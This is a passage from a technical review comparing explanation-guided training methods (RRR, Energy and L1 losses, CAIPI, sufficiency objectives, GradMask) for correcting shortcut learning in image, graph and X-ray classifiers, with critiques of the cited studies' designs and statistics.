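Even an explainer that runs on every architecture can behave differently across them. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Nishankar and colleagues found that the hottest point of the GradCAM map fell inside the box around the object in 98% of images. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a cheaper form of attention, it did so in 55%, below the 61% expected from a random point. LIME and integrated gradients both reached 90% on EfficientViT-B2, so the network was probably using the object and GradCAM was failing to show it. In that case, an explanation loss built on GradCAM would penalize the network for using parts of the image it hadn't used. Between pairs of networks, the rankings of explainers had an average correlation of only 0.35.

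Finally, some networks may rely less on the shortcut before anyone corrects them, which leaves less for feedback to improve. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) planted a white patch whose position revealed the class, and found that three kinds of network relied on it to different degrees. But a network's size and age may matter more than its type. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) compared models of similar size and found that newer ones resisted shortcuts better than older ones. The best convolutional network and the best transformer each scored about 52% on the group of images where it did worst.

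To detect whether networks differ in how much they rely on the shortcut, a study has to report how the uncorrected networks perform once the shortcut is removed, ideally compared with networks trained without the shortcut. To detect a misleading explainer, a study has to test how faithful its explanations are on each network. Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark could not isolate any effect of architecture because it changed the network along with the dataset.

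### Training with boxes around objects

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) used two standard collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. A photograph can show several kinds of object, and the network has to name them all. The feedback was the rectangular boxes that come with the datasets, so nobody looked at the network's explanations before drawing them. Boxes take less work to draw than outlines, but they include some background.

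Most of the experiments used three versions of ResNet-50, each with its own explainer. The standard version was paired with input-times-gradient. The second version, X-DNN, was paired with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the image changes from a blank to its full form. This normally takes many passes through the network, but X-DNN needs only one. The third version, B-cos, is built so that, for any given image, the whole network amounts to one set of weights on the pixels. A pixel's contribution to the prediction is its weight times its value.

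Rao and colleagues compared four explanation losses. Suppose an attribution map has four cells, with scores of 1.0 and 0.2 inside the box and 0.4 and 0.4 outside it.

| Explanation loss | What it computes | Loss here | Loss if the outside scores fall to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | minus the share of the total score inside the box | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| L1 | average gap between score and mask | 0.40 | 0.20 |
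| RRR* | sum of squared scores outside the box | 0.32 | 0 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | average of −log(score) inside the box | 0.80 | 0.80 |

RRR* is the RRR penalty applied to any explainer, and L1 is the MAE loss used in the text experiments. The Energy loss and RRR* reach their minimum once nothing outside the box scores above zero. L1 reaches its minimum only when every cell in the box also has the top score.

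Cross-entropy is a pure reward that doesn't directly penalize using the background, and it barely changed the attribution maps. This is better evidence against relying on rewards alone than the simplified HINT could provide. However, training broke down when Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) tried this loss in their reproducibility study of the same work, so the result needs repeating.

The researchers also applied the loss at different depths, either at the input, at the last convolutional layer, or at one of three layers in between. They trained each combination with three values of λ. They kept every saved model that no other beat on all their measures, so the results are trade-off curves rather than single scores.

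### The best loss depended on the measure

Rao and colleagues measured the maps in two ways. The energy-based pointing game (EPG) is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the box and the part of the map above a threshold. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 on every network, and L1 nearly always gave the best trade-off between IoU and F1. The same pattern held for B-cos versions of a small vision transformer and of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network.

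Which loss did best depended on the measure and hardly at all on the architecture. Each loss did best on the measure closest to its own formula, just as RRR and RRR-G each did best under their own explainer. The Energy loss is EPG with a minus sign, and L1 rewards filling the box, much as IoU does. A more independent test used the exact object outlines available for some of the VOC photographs. Of the attribution inside the box, a larger share fell on the object itself with the Energy loss than with L1, on all three versions of ResNet-50.

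The networks differed when the loss was applied at the input. With the Energy loss on VOC, B-cos reached an EPG of 71.7 and an F1 of 79.4%, X-DNN reached 62.3 and 68.9%, and the standard network reached 55.8 and 69.0%. When the loss was applied at the last layer, all three networks improved.

In the paper's supplement, the researchers attribute the poor IoU results of the standard network and X-DNN at the input to noisy attribution maps, which may be difficult to train on. If so, the explainer is the cause. The last-layer results fit this explanation, since GradCAM worked on all three networks there. But each network had its own explainer at the input, so the study can't separate the effect of the explainer from that of the network.

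The best combination for clear, detailed maps was therefore B-cos with the Energy loss at the input. The existing B-cos code did not allow training on its explanations, so the researchers had to write a version that did. Applying the loss at an intermediate layer instead made training 1.4 to 2 times faster, often with little drop in the quality of the input-level maps.

Training could improve both the maps and F1 at either layer of X-DNN, but only at the last layer of the standard network. One X-DNN model gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1. Most models lost some F1 as their maps improved. This is unsurprising because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a person in the picture is still a useful clue that there is a bicycle.

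Sauter and colleagues repeated part of the study on COCO, training 18 of the roughly 480 corrected models, once each. The Energy loss again had the best EPG throughout. But gains in both the maps and F1 appeared mostly with B-cos, so the finding about which networks become more accurate did not carry over. They also found that EPG correlated strongly with box size (0.82), which makes large objects look better explained. On 100 photographs with a single label, 35% of the attribution fell inside the box but only 16% on the object.

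### Loose boxes and few boxes

To imitate careless annotation, Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% during training. The Energy loss gave nearly the same results as before, while L1 got steadily worse. This follows from the formulas, since a larger box contains more background and L1 pushes the explanation to fill the whole box. The result held for all three versions of ResNet-50. In the reproduction, L1 began to score worse on both EPG and F1 than training without feedback when the boxes were 25% too large.

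At least for B-cos, a few boxes were enough. With boxes for 1% of the VOC training images, or 25 photographs, the Energy loss raised EPG by up to 23.0 points and lowered F1 by 0.3. The gain in IoU was much smaller, at most 1.4 points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. In these tests, the researchers used λ values about 100 times larger for the Energy loss to make up for the missing boxes. Sauter and colleagues found that exact outlines for 8% of the images worked no better than boxes for 8%.

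### Birds on the wrong background

None of these tests removed a shortcut, so Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, every land bird is on land and every water bird is on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. They supplied boxes for 1% of the training images. To choose which saved model to keep, they used images that still contained the shortcut, as a real project might have to.

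They trained the networks to recognise the bird in one task, where the area inside the box was relevant, and the background in the other, where the area outside the box was relevant. The table gives the percentage accuracy with the Energy loss on all test images. The corrected results are averages of four runs, and the uncorrected results are averages of two.

| Network and layer | Bird: uncorrected | Bird: corrected | Background: uncorrected | Background: corrected |
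|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, input | 70.8 | 71.2 ± 1.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 ± 2.9 |
| Standard, last | 70.8 | 78.1 ± 2.6 | 78.1 | 78.9 ± 1.9 |
| X-DNN, input | 69.1 | 73.1 ± 3.4 | 79.6 | 82.6 ± 2.0 |
| X-DNN, last | 69.1 | 71.9 ± 4.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 ± 0.9 |
| B-cos, input | 68.7 | 71.2 ± 0.1 | 80.1 | 83.6 ± 1.1 |
| B-cos, last | 68.7 | 71.1 ± 0.9 | 80.1 | 83.2 ± 1.1 |

B-cos had the best maps on VOC, but its accuracy at recognising birds rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the standard network with the loss applied at the last layer. The difference is larger for land birds on water, where B-cos rose from 37.2% to 40.4% and the standard network from 39.6% to 56.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the corrected B-cos network was still mostly following the background on these images. The main paper's "worst group" figures for B-cos, a rise from 43.4% to 56.1%, are for water birds on land,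 which B-cos classified more accurately.

When the task was to recognise the background, using the same photographs and boxes, the order reversed. B-cos gained 3.5 points, while the standard network gained 0.8 at the last layer and lost 3.0 at the input. So neither network was easier to correct on both tasks. When Sauter and colleagues repeated the bird task once with B-cos, it gained 7.0 points, almost as much as the standard network had gained in the original experiment.

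This experiment can detect differences in how much the uncorrected networks rely on the shortcut. On the bird task, they started within about two points of each other overall, although the standard network was already 10 points ahead of B-cos on water birds on land. Starting reliance therefore explains little of the seven-point gap after correction. The gap could come from the explainer, the network, or λ, which was the same for all three.

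### Four graph networks

A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list with information from the linked nodes. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) tested four common architectures, GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and GAT, which differ mainly in how a node combines information from its neighbours. GAT, for example, learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

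The researchers planted a shortcut in two datasets. ER-color contains 1,000 random graphs of 50 nodes, each with one of two small patterns attached, and the pattern determines the label. In the training graphs, an extra purple or cyan node also reveals the label. CPatchMNIST contains handwritten digits converted into graphs in which each node is a patch of the image. Patches in two corners have a colour that matches the digit in training but is random at test.

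The explanation loss is a variant of RRR that computes the share of the squared input gradients on irrelevant nodes. Using a share prevents the model from lowering the loss just by shrinking the gradients everywhere, including on the relevant parts, as it can with RRR. In the main experiment, every training graph had a correct mask. The table gives accuracy in percent on test graphs where the shortcut no longer worked, averaged over five seeds.

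| Architecture | ER-color: uncorrected | ER-color: corrected | CPatchMNIST: uncorrected | CPatchMNIST: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4 | 71.2 ± 20.7 | 26.3 ± 12.6 | 30.6 ± 2.9 |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2 | 74.2 ± 21.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 33.4 ± 1.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2 | 70.5 ± 17.8 | 31.5 ± 6.9 | 30.7 ± 1.9 |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2 | 74.3 ± 18.7 | 22.6 ± 3.9 | 25.3 ± 9.4 |

On ER-color, all four architectures improved and ended within four points of each other. The large standard deviations suggest that some runs recovered almost completely while others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. The architectures that started lowest gained the most, as we would expect if they differed mainly in how much they relied on the shortcut. But some of this pattern is automatic, because a score that was low by chance before correction also makes the gain look bigger.

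GraphSAGE on CPatchMNIST is the exception, with a drop of 0.8 points. Younesian and colleagues give no reason for it. GraphSAGE had the highest uncorrected score on that dataset, so it may have relied less on the coloured patches and had less to gain. Chance explains the drop equally well, since its standard error is about 3 points. The gains for GCN and GAT on the same dataset are also smaller than their standard errors, so only GIN clearly improved.

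GIN's uncorrected score of 0.2% is puzzling, because with ten digits and random colours, even a network that used only the colours should be right about 10% of the time. Either the test colours almost always matched a wrong digit, or the score is a fraction that should read 20%. If it should read 20%, GIN's gain would be 13 points rather than 33.

The study has no networks trained without the shortcut, so we can't tell whether GraphSAGE's 31.5% was close to the best it could do. We also can't tell whether the explainer was misleading, because the study used only input gradients and did not test their faithfulness. All four architectures can use input gradients, so the study includes no case where the technique can't be applied. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) examines how architecture affects explanations, and notes that an earlier broad comparison of explainers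 had used a single architecture.

The settings also differed between architectures. On CPatchMNIST, tuning set λ to 19 for GCN and 72 for GraphSAGE, and the networks had three or five layers. The researchers kept training after the networks had begun to overfit, to make the reliance on the shortcut visible. A developer who stopped earlier might have had a better uncorrected network and less to gain from feedback.

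Earlier in the year, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) tested the same four architectures in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found a different exception, GIN. They used a similar penalty on two artificial datasets and two sets of molecules, splitting each dataset by a property such as molecular weight, then training on one part and testing on the others. GAT gained the most and GraphSAGE never lost accuracy, but GIN got worse in two of the four splits of one molecular dataset. For each split, they reported only the best of the three test results, which favours the technique, so the losses are more convincing than the gains. They suggest that the experts' masks may have been incomplete, or that the masks disrupt GIN's use of a graph's overall structure. GIN's clear gain on the digit graphs suggests that any such conflict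 depends on the data.

### Choosing which graphs to annotate

Experts can rarely mark every graph, so Younesian and colleagues also tested four ways of choosing which ones to annotate: at random, or by selecting those with the least certain predictions, the attributions spread most evenly over the nodes, or the most concentrated attributions. The idea behind the last option is that shortcuts are simple, so a network that relies on one should focus on a few nodes. The annotation budget was about 110 of the 700 training graphs for ER-color and about 510 graphs for CPatchMNIST. For this test, the ER-color graphs had between 1 and 25 misleading nodes, so that some were more informative than others.

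The table gives accuracy averaged over the four architectures.

| Graphs chosen | ER-color | CPatchMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.9 | 28.0 |
| Least certain prediction | 63.0 | 24.3 |
| Most even attributions | 58.9 | 28.7 |
| Most concentrated attributions | 59.3 | 28.3 |

The averages give little support for Younesian and colleagues' conclusions that active selection generally beats random choice and that choosing the most concentrated attributions is the most consistent strategy. Active selection beat random choice in 11 of 24 cases, counting each strategy on each architecture and dataset separately. The best of the three active strategies beat random choice in six of eight settings, but picking the best of three noisy results afterwards makes that likely even if none of the strategies helps. Random choice came first in the other two settings, both of which used GIN, and the researchers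 leave the reason to future work.

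## Changing the training data or constraining the explanation

Developers can use a mask of the object in two ways. They can alter the training images outside the object to make counterexamples, as CAIPI does, or penalise the network when its attribution map highlights areas outside the object, as RRR does. Counterexamples and RRR performed almost equally in Friedrich and colleagues' tests on images of digits and clothing, but the shortcut was always a small grey square. Dembinsky and colleagues varied the shortcut and gave both kinds of technique the same masks. Altering the images improved accuracy on shifted data more, while penalising the map improved plausibility more.

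### One mask, four objectives

Each image in their dataset shows an item of clothing, pasted at a random size, angle and position onto a small photograph. The network has to name the item, which belongs to one of ten classes. The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a background whose subject depends on the clothing class
- a colour cast, which tints the whole image

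The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but in only 10% of the shifted test images, which is chance level. The researchers trained a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a vision transformer. They added one of four objectives, weighted by λ, to the ordinary prediction loss.

| Objective | Image used | What the added loss penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the object on a plain background | wrong answers |
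| Uncertainty | the image with the object covered | any departure from equal probabilities for all ten classes |
| Invariance | the original image | the share of attribution outside the object |
| Alignment | the original image | low similarity between the attribution map and the mask |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training data. The Sufficiency image is a counterexample, and λ, rather than the number of copies, controls its influence. Invariance and Alignment are explanation losses that use input gradients.

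Suppose an attribution map has two cells on the object, scoring 0.3 and 0.1, and two outside it, scoring 0.4 and 0.2. The Invariance loss is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The Alignment loss, which is one minus the cosine similarity of the map and the mask, is 0.48. If all the attribution moves to a single cell on the object, the Invariance loss falls to zero, but the Alignment loss falls only to 0.29 because it also penalizes uneven coverage of the object.

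### What each objective improved

Sufficiency raised accuracy on the shifted images by up to 4.8 points on average, while the explanation losses raised it by at most 1.6. It helped most clearly with the coloured square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Uncertainty rarely helped, and none of the objectives did much when the shortcut was weak or absent, since there was little to correct.

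Dembinsky and colleagues also checked what the networks relied on, without an explainer. They compared each network's accuracy when shown only the object with its accuracy when shown only the shortcut. The sufficiency objective shifted the networks towards the object more reliably than the other objectives did, again mainly for squares and strong backgrounds.

Plausibility, measured mainly by Importance Mass (the share of attribution that falls on the object), followed a different pattern. Invariance and Alignment raised Importance Mass by up to 14 points on average, and Sufficiency raised it less. When the explainer is the input gradient, Importance Mass equals one minus the Invariance loss, except that the loss uses explanations of the correct class in training and the metric uses explanations of the predicted class in testing.

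The other five explainers provide a better test. Two of them, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image), showed similar gains. The gains were weaker and less consistent under LIME, SHAP (a relative of LIME) and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. These three alter the image and record how the output changes, so they are closer to a test of behaviour.

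### How a map can improve while the shortcut survives

The two-feature model from earlier is linear, so its gradient with respect to the shortcut x₂ is the same everywhere, and a strong enough penalty on it works. A neural network can satisfy the penalty in another way. Suppose its output depends on the shortcut through this curve:

g(x₂) = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2

The shortcut x₂ is always −1 or +1 in the training data, and g(x₂) equals x₂ at both values, so the model copies the shortcut perfectly. The slope of g, 1.5(1 − x₂²), is zero there. RRR's loss is therefore zero, and an input-gradient map would give x₂ no importance, yet flipping x₂ would still reverse the prediction. A counterexample with x₂ flipped would expose the problem.

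Heo and colleagues proved a related result for Gaussian processes, statistical models that fit smooth curves to data. Even if the gradient is zero at every training point, the output can still change with the shortcut unless the model is very smooth. They saw the same thing in a small neural network, whose decision boundary was unaffected by the shortcut at the training points but curved between them. Stronger regularisation straightened the boundary, but too much smoothing can stop a model from learning valid features.

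Sufficiency also has a gap, because a network could learn to use the shortcut when it is present and the object when it is not. In the two-feature model, adding copies with x₂ set to zero lets the valid feature overtake the shortcut once λ passes 0.82, but the shortcut's weight never falls below 0.36 at any λ. RRR needs a λ of only 0.45 in the same model and can push that weight arbitrarily close to zero. The advantage of altering the data therefore depends on networks being nonlinear.

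The result also depends on how the developer alters the data. On the version of the digits where a decoy fills half the image, Heo and colleagues got 29.5% accuracy by adding random noise to the decoy, compared with 72.5% for RRR. Every pixel of the decoy reveals the label, so a network can average the noise away. In their linear analysis, D noisy shortcut pixels together get D/(D + K) of the weight, where K is the precision of the valid feature. If K is 10, a single shortcut pixel gets 9% of the weight, but 100 of them get 91%. Training on the most harmful changes instead of random ones reached 67.6% on the same digits. On photographs of plant leaves, that method beat RRR, 79.8% to 72.4%.

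*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports the opposite order for noise, using masks of everyday objects and a ResNet-50. Adding noise outside the object in training images raised "core accuracy" by 7.2 points, a gradient penalty raised it by 2.4, and the two together raised it by 11.8. But core accuracy is measured on images with random noise outside the object, so some of the first technique's lead may come from training on such images.

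### Why masking fails for a colour cast

Sufficiency's gains were weaker and less systematic when the images had a colour cast. Replacing the background removes a square in the corner, but it leaves the tint on the object, and that tint still predicts the label. Counterexamples with half masks failed for the same reason on Friedrich and colleagues' clothing images.

Explanation losses don't solve this problem either. A network can detect the tint in the object's own pixels, so it can rely entirely on the shortcut and still produce a plausible map. Invariance and Alignment became more competitive with Sufficiency here, but their gains were small.

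The difficulty comes from the feedback, because a mask can show where the evidence is but not which property of those pixels matters. If someone told the developers that colour was irrelevant, they could randomise the tint in the copies. The ClArC methods, which correct a direction inside the network, start from this kind of feedback.

### Why faithfulness followed neither gain

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues deleted pixels in steps of 5%, starting once with the highest-scoring pixels and once with the lowest-scoring. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Their measure, the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), adds up the difference between the two cases and gives the early steps much more weight.

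DDS did not consistently rise with either accuracy or plausibility. On ResNet18, Invariance and Alignment improved DDS in some settings, mainly for the gradient-based explainers. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the object but lowered DDS for all six explainers.

An uncorrected network can have very faithful explanations. If it relies on the coloured square and its map highlights the square, deleting the square changes the prediction, so the map scores well. When the researchers applied all four objectives together to the strongest square shortcut, the network relied more on the object and its maps became more plausible, but DDS fell. They suggest that training changed the maps more than it changed the network's behaviour, so the maps understated how sensitive the network still was to the square.

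The formula may also give higher scores when a network relies on a small shortcut. A square can disappear in the first step or two, but a network that has learned to recognise a shoe may still recognise one with part of it missing. If the prediction stays the same through the first five of the 20 steps, the map loses 67% of the highest possible score. A drop in DDS could therefore partly reflect a change in what the network uses.

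### How the design affects the comparison

For each objective and dataset, the main results use the λ with the highest accuracy on the shifted test images. In an appendix, the researchers say they tuned λ on validation data, which is hard to reconcile with this. Picking the best of five values inflates the gains. If all five were equally good, the best would beat the average by about 1.2 standard errors through luck alone. The researchers tried five values for every objective, so luck probably doesn't explain Sufficiency's lead, but it may account for part of the 1.6 points.

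The range of λ is a bigger concern. It went up only to 1, and the Invariance loss was sometimes 100 times smaller than the prediction loss, a much larger gap than the tenfold difference that Ross and colleagues found harmless. Dembinsky and colleagues considered the range wide enough because small values already changed the maps and larger ones added little. But their results show that the maps can change while the model's behaviour stays the same, as happened in the two-feature model when λ was slightly too low. Larger values might have helped the explanation losses here too.

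Sufficiency may also have benefited from how the researchers chose which version of each corrected network to keep. They kept the one with the lowest total loss on validation images, including the added objective. With Sufficiency, that total includes errors on objects shown without their backgrounds, so it favours versions that can work without the square. The explanation losses included no comparable check on the network's behaviour.

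Besides having different architectures, the two networks used different learning rates and batch sizes. ResNet18 also started from random weights, while the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet. The transformer was more accurate before correction and gained less from it, possibly because of its pretraining. Both networks showed the same qualitative pattern, so the ranking of the objectives isn't specific to one of them.

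### The same objectives in a different order

The four objectives come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which trained networks to answer questions about images. The networks received a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and the feedback marked which objects mattered for the answer. The shifted test had a different mix of question types. The table shows results on artificial scenes of simple shapes. Accuracy is in percent, and plausibility is the rank correlation between the network's scores for the objects and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

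| Added objective | Accuracy, same mix | Accuracy, shifted mix | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Removing random objects | 71.7 | 39.1 | 17.3 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9 | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3 | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 71.4 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| All four | 72.8 | 43.8 | 22.7 |

Alignment did slightly better than Sufficiency here, although similar results in the study have margins of error of about a point. Only 1.8 points of Sufficiency's 4.1-point gain can be credited to the human feedback, because removing objects at random produced the rest.

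Sufficiency may have lost its lead because of the kind of shift. The misleading pattern was in the questions, and removing irrelevant objects from the image doesn't change the question. Every altered copy therefore still contains the shortcut, as with the colour cast.

Combining all four objectives gave the best accuracy in this study, but in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments the combination often did worse than Sufficiency alone. They suggest that tuning the four weights together might have helped. But Ying and colleagues also tuned each weight separately in the comparison above, so the difference probably comes from the tasks.

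The combined network was the most accurate, but its explanations were less plausible than those of the uncorrected network. To see when plausibility matters, the researchers analysed four million predictions. They estimated that when an explanation was faithful, the network was right about 90% of the time if the explanation fully matched the human one, and about 12% of the time if it matched least. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

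The gains depended on real feedback. With random feedback, the combined objectives lowered accuracy on the shifted questions from the uncorrected network's 36.8% to 33.3%. Other researchers had found that earlier techniques of this kind kept their gains even with random annotations.

### Better maps without better diagnoses

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found a similar mismatch in chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one image collection and 10% from another. The test data reversed those shares. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The other task was to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, and the masks were boxes around the affected areas.

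They compared several techniques on a ResNet-18, with ten runs each. "Masked images" means training only on X-rays with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff trains on whole X-rays but penalises differences between the network's activations for an X-ray and its shuffled copy. GradMask, like RRR, penalises input gradients outside the mask. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap compares the input-gradient map with the mask, and 1 is a perfect match.

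| Technique | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia without shortcut: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

On the heart task, masked images gave the highest AUC without improving the maps, while GradMask and ActDiff improved both. On the pneumonia task, GradMask had the best maps but diagnosed no better than chance, and ActDiff had the best AUC but slightly worse maps than the uncorrected network. AUC and map quality can therefore improve together, but neither reliably predicts the other.

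The gradient penalties do best in the last column. When the pneumonia data had no shortcut, GradMask and RRR barely lowered the network's AUC, whereas ActDiff lowered it by 0.16 and training on masked images left the network no better than chance. Networks trained only on masked images were not given a whole X-ray until the test, which may explain their result, but it can't explain ActDiff's, because ActDiff trains on whole X-rays. Altering the images is therefore riskier than penalising gradients for a team that isn't sure its data contain a shortcut.

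Viviano and colleagues point out that the masks can't remove a misleading cue that lies inside them. Two hospitals' X-rays may differ in contrast or sharpness everywhere, including over the heart. This shortcut would then be more like a colour cast over the whole image than a coloured square in one part of it.

### CAIPI, RRR and a hybrid

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* compares CAIPI, RRR and a hybrid that applies RRR's loss after adding CAIPI's counterexamples. The comparison used 1,830 photographs, each showing one person whom a researcher had labelled male or female. Networks for this task often rely on stereotyped surroundings. The researchers used existing outlines of the people in place of human feedback.

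They tested 22 settings on one architecture, EfficientNet-B0. The table shows the uncorrected network and, for each technique, the setting with the greatest overlap between map and outline. Overlap is the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Technique | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.316 | 74.58% |
| CAIPI | 0.502 | 66.10% |
| RRR | 0.356 | 72.35% |
| Hybrid | 0.487 | 73.32% |

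These results match Dembinsky and colleagues' finding that better maps need not bring better predictions. Overlap rose in most settings, but accuracy rose in only two, to 75.42% with CAIPI and 74.85% with a hybrid. The results differ on which kind of technique improves the maps, because here altering the images raised plausibility much more than the explanation loss did.

Neither point is strong evidence. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the lower accuracy may only mean that the networks stopped using stereotyped surroundings. The choice of photographs for feedback mattered more than the technique. With five counterexamples per photograph, CAIPI's overlap was 0.502 when the researchers chose photographs the network classified confidently and correctly, and 0.229 when they chose uncertain ones.

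The test set may also have been very small. The study lists 1,198 training photographs and 257 each for validation and testing, which leaves 118 of the 1,830 unaccounted for. The accuracies of the uncorrected network and all six CAIPI settings correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 118, but not out of 257. If the test set had 118 photographs, CAIPI's improvement from 74.58% to 75.42% means it classified one more photograph correctly. The figures for RRR and the hybrid fit neither 118 nor 257.

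The researchers also report a fairer balance of errors between women and men. Women accounted for 53.8% of the uncorrected network's mistakes and 52.0% of those made by the CAIPI network with the best maps. But that network made more mistakes on both groups. Misclassified women rose from 13.7% to 17.6% of all test photographs, and misclassified men from 11.7% to 16.3%.

### When explanation losses help

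Dembinsky and colleagues argue that explanation losses can still be useful when the target has a causal basis. They cite *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025), a study of metal fatigue in which a model finds the tip of a crack from measurements of how the metal's surface has moved. Physics predicts where stress concentrates around the tip, so the researchers could calculate a target map instead of asking people to draw one.

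The researchers trained ten networks with each of four targets and ten with no target. The first target marked all areas of high stress equally, and the second faded as the stress decreased. The researchers deliberately aimed the other two at corners of the image. Reliability is the share of measurements, here from a very different specimen, for which the network marked exactly one connected region. The faithfulness error measures how closely the output matches the original after the researchers delete the highlighted areas, so lower is better.

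| Target | Validation loss | Reliability | Faithfulness error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress, yes or no | 0.67 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High stress, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 ± 0.28 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.60 |

Both physical targets lowered the validation loss and made the explanations more faithful, while neither misleading target made them more faithful. This supports the defence, and the misleading targets were a fair control. But the graded target, which came from the same stress calculation, had the lowest reliability of all, so a causal basis was not enough to ensure good results on unfamiliar data. Reliability is also a limited measure, since a network can mark exactly one region but in the wrong place. Talies and colleagues acknowledge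 that they kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which makes the results a best case.

The misleading targets also show that maps and predictions can be only loosely connected. Networks trained to highlight an irrelevant corner did at least as well on the validation data as those trained with no target. The researchers suggest that any target helped a little if it drew the network away from the crack path, where the measurements are noisy.

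Researchers can also design explanation losses that a misleading gradient can't satisfy. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* proposes a version of RRR that varies the masked features around each training example and penalises the largest gradient it finds. This would penalise the curve g(x₂), whose slope is zero at −1 and +1 but 1.5 at 0. The study reports about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, including Heo and colleagues' combination of RRR with altered data.

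Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, built an explanation loss from altered images. Their explainer divides an image into regions and looks for the ones that best support the prediction. If the top region v lies outside the mask, the loss is:

L = p(correct class | only v visible) + 1 − p(correct class | v removed)

To lower this loss, the network has to become less confident when given only the irrelevant region and more confident when that region is missing. The first part resembles Uncertainty and the second resembles Sufficiency, except that the explainer chooses what to remove. Chen and colleagues trained other networks on images altered with the same masks, without any explanation loss, and this did not fully account for their method's gains in image classification.

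## Comparisons with methods that use no explanation

Most comparisons so far set techniques that use explanations against each other or against an uncorrected network. A team that already knows the shortcut can use a simpler method, which is to give more weight to the training images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared two such methods with three that use explanations. The explanation-based methods mostly did better, but the data contained very few exceptions to the shortcut, and the methods did not all receive the same information.

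### Group labels and worst-group accuracy

Methods that use no explanation often need group labels, which record both the class of an image and whether the shortcut is present. Two classes and one shortcut make four groups. Suppose nearly all the cancerous tissue in a dataset comes from a hospital whose images are pink, and nearly all the healthy tissue comes from one whose images are purple. The minority groups are then purple cancerous tissue and pink healthy tissue.

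If those two groups make up 2% of the images, a network that uses only colour classifies 98% of them correctly. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%. Its average group accuracy, which counts all four groups equally, is 50%.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of the network, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the valid features and the last layer gives them too little weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) usually trains the whole network. It multiplies each group's loss by a weight and keeps raising the weights of the groups with the highest losses.

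The two-feature model from earlier shows why this can work. Suppose the shortcut x₂ contradicts the label in 2% of the training examples. Least squares gives w₁ = 0.15 and w₂ = 0.84, so the model follows the shortcut and gets all of those examples wrong. If those examples are given half the total weight, w₁ becomes 0.8 and w₂ becomes 0, and accuracy is 90% in every group. The model stops following the shortcut once their share of the total weight passes 10%.

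Counterexamples serve the same purpose, except that the developer creates the exceptions instead of finding them. If the shortcut always matches the label, there are no exceptions to find, so the developer can't use DFR or Group DRO.

### Eight exceptions per group

Delzer and Bender used five sources of images, each with two classes and one designated shortcut.

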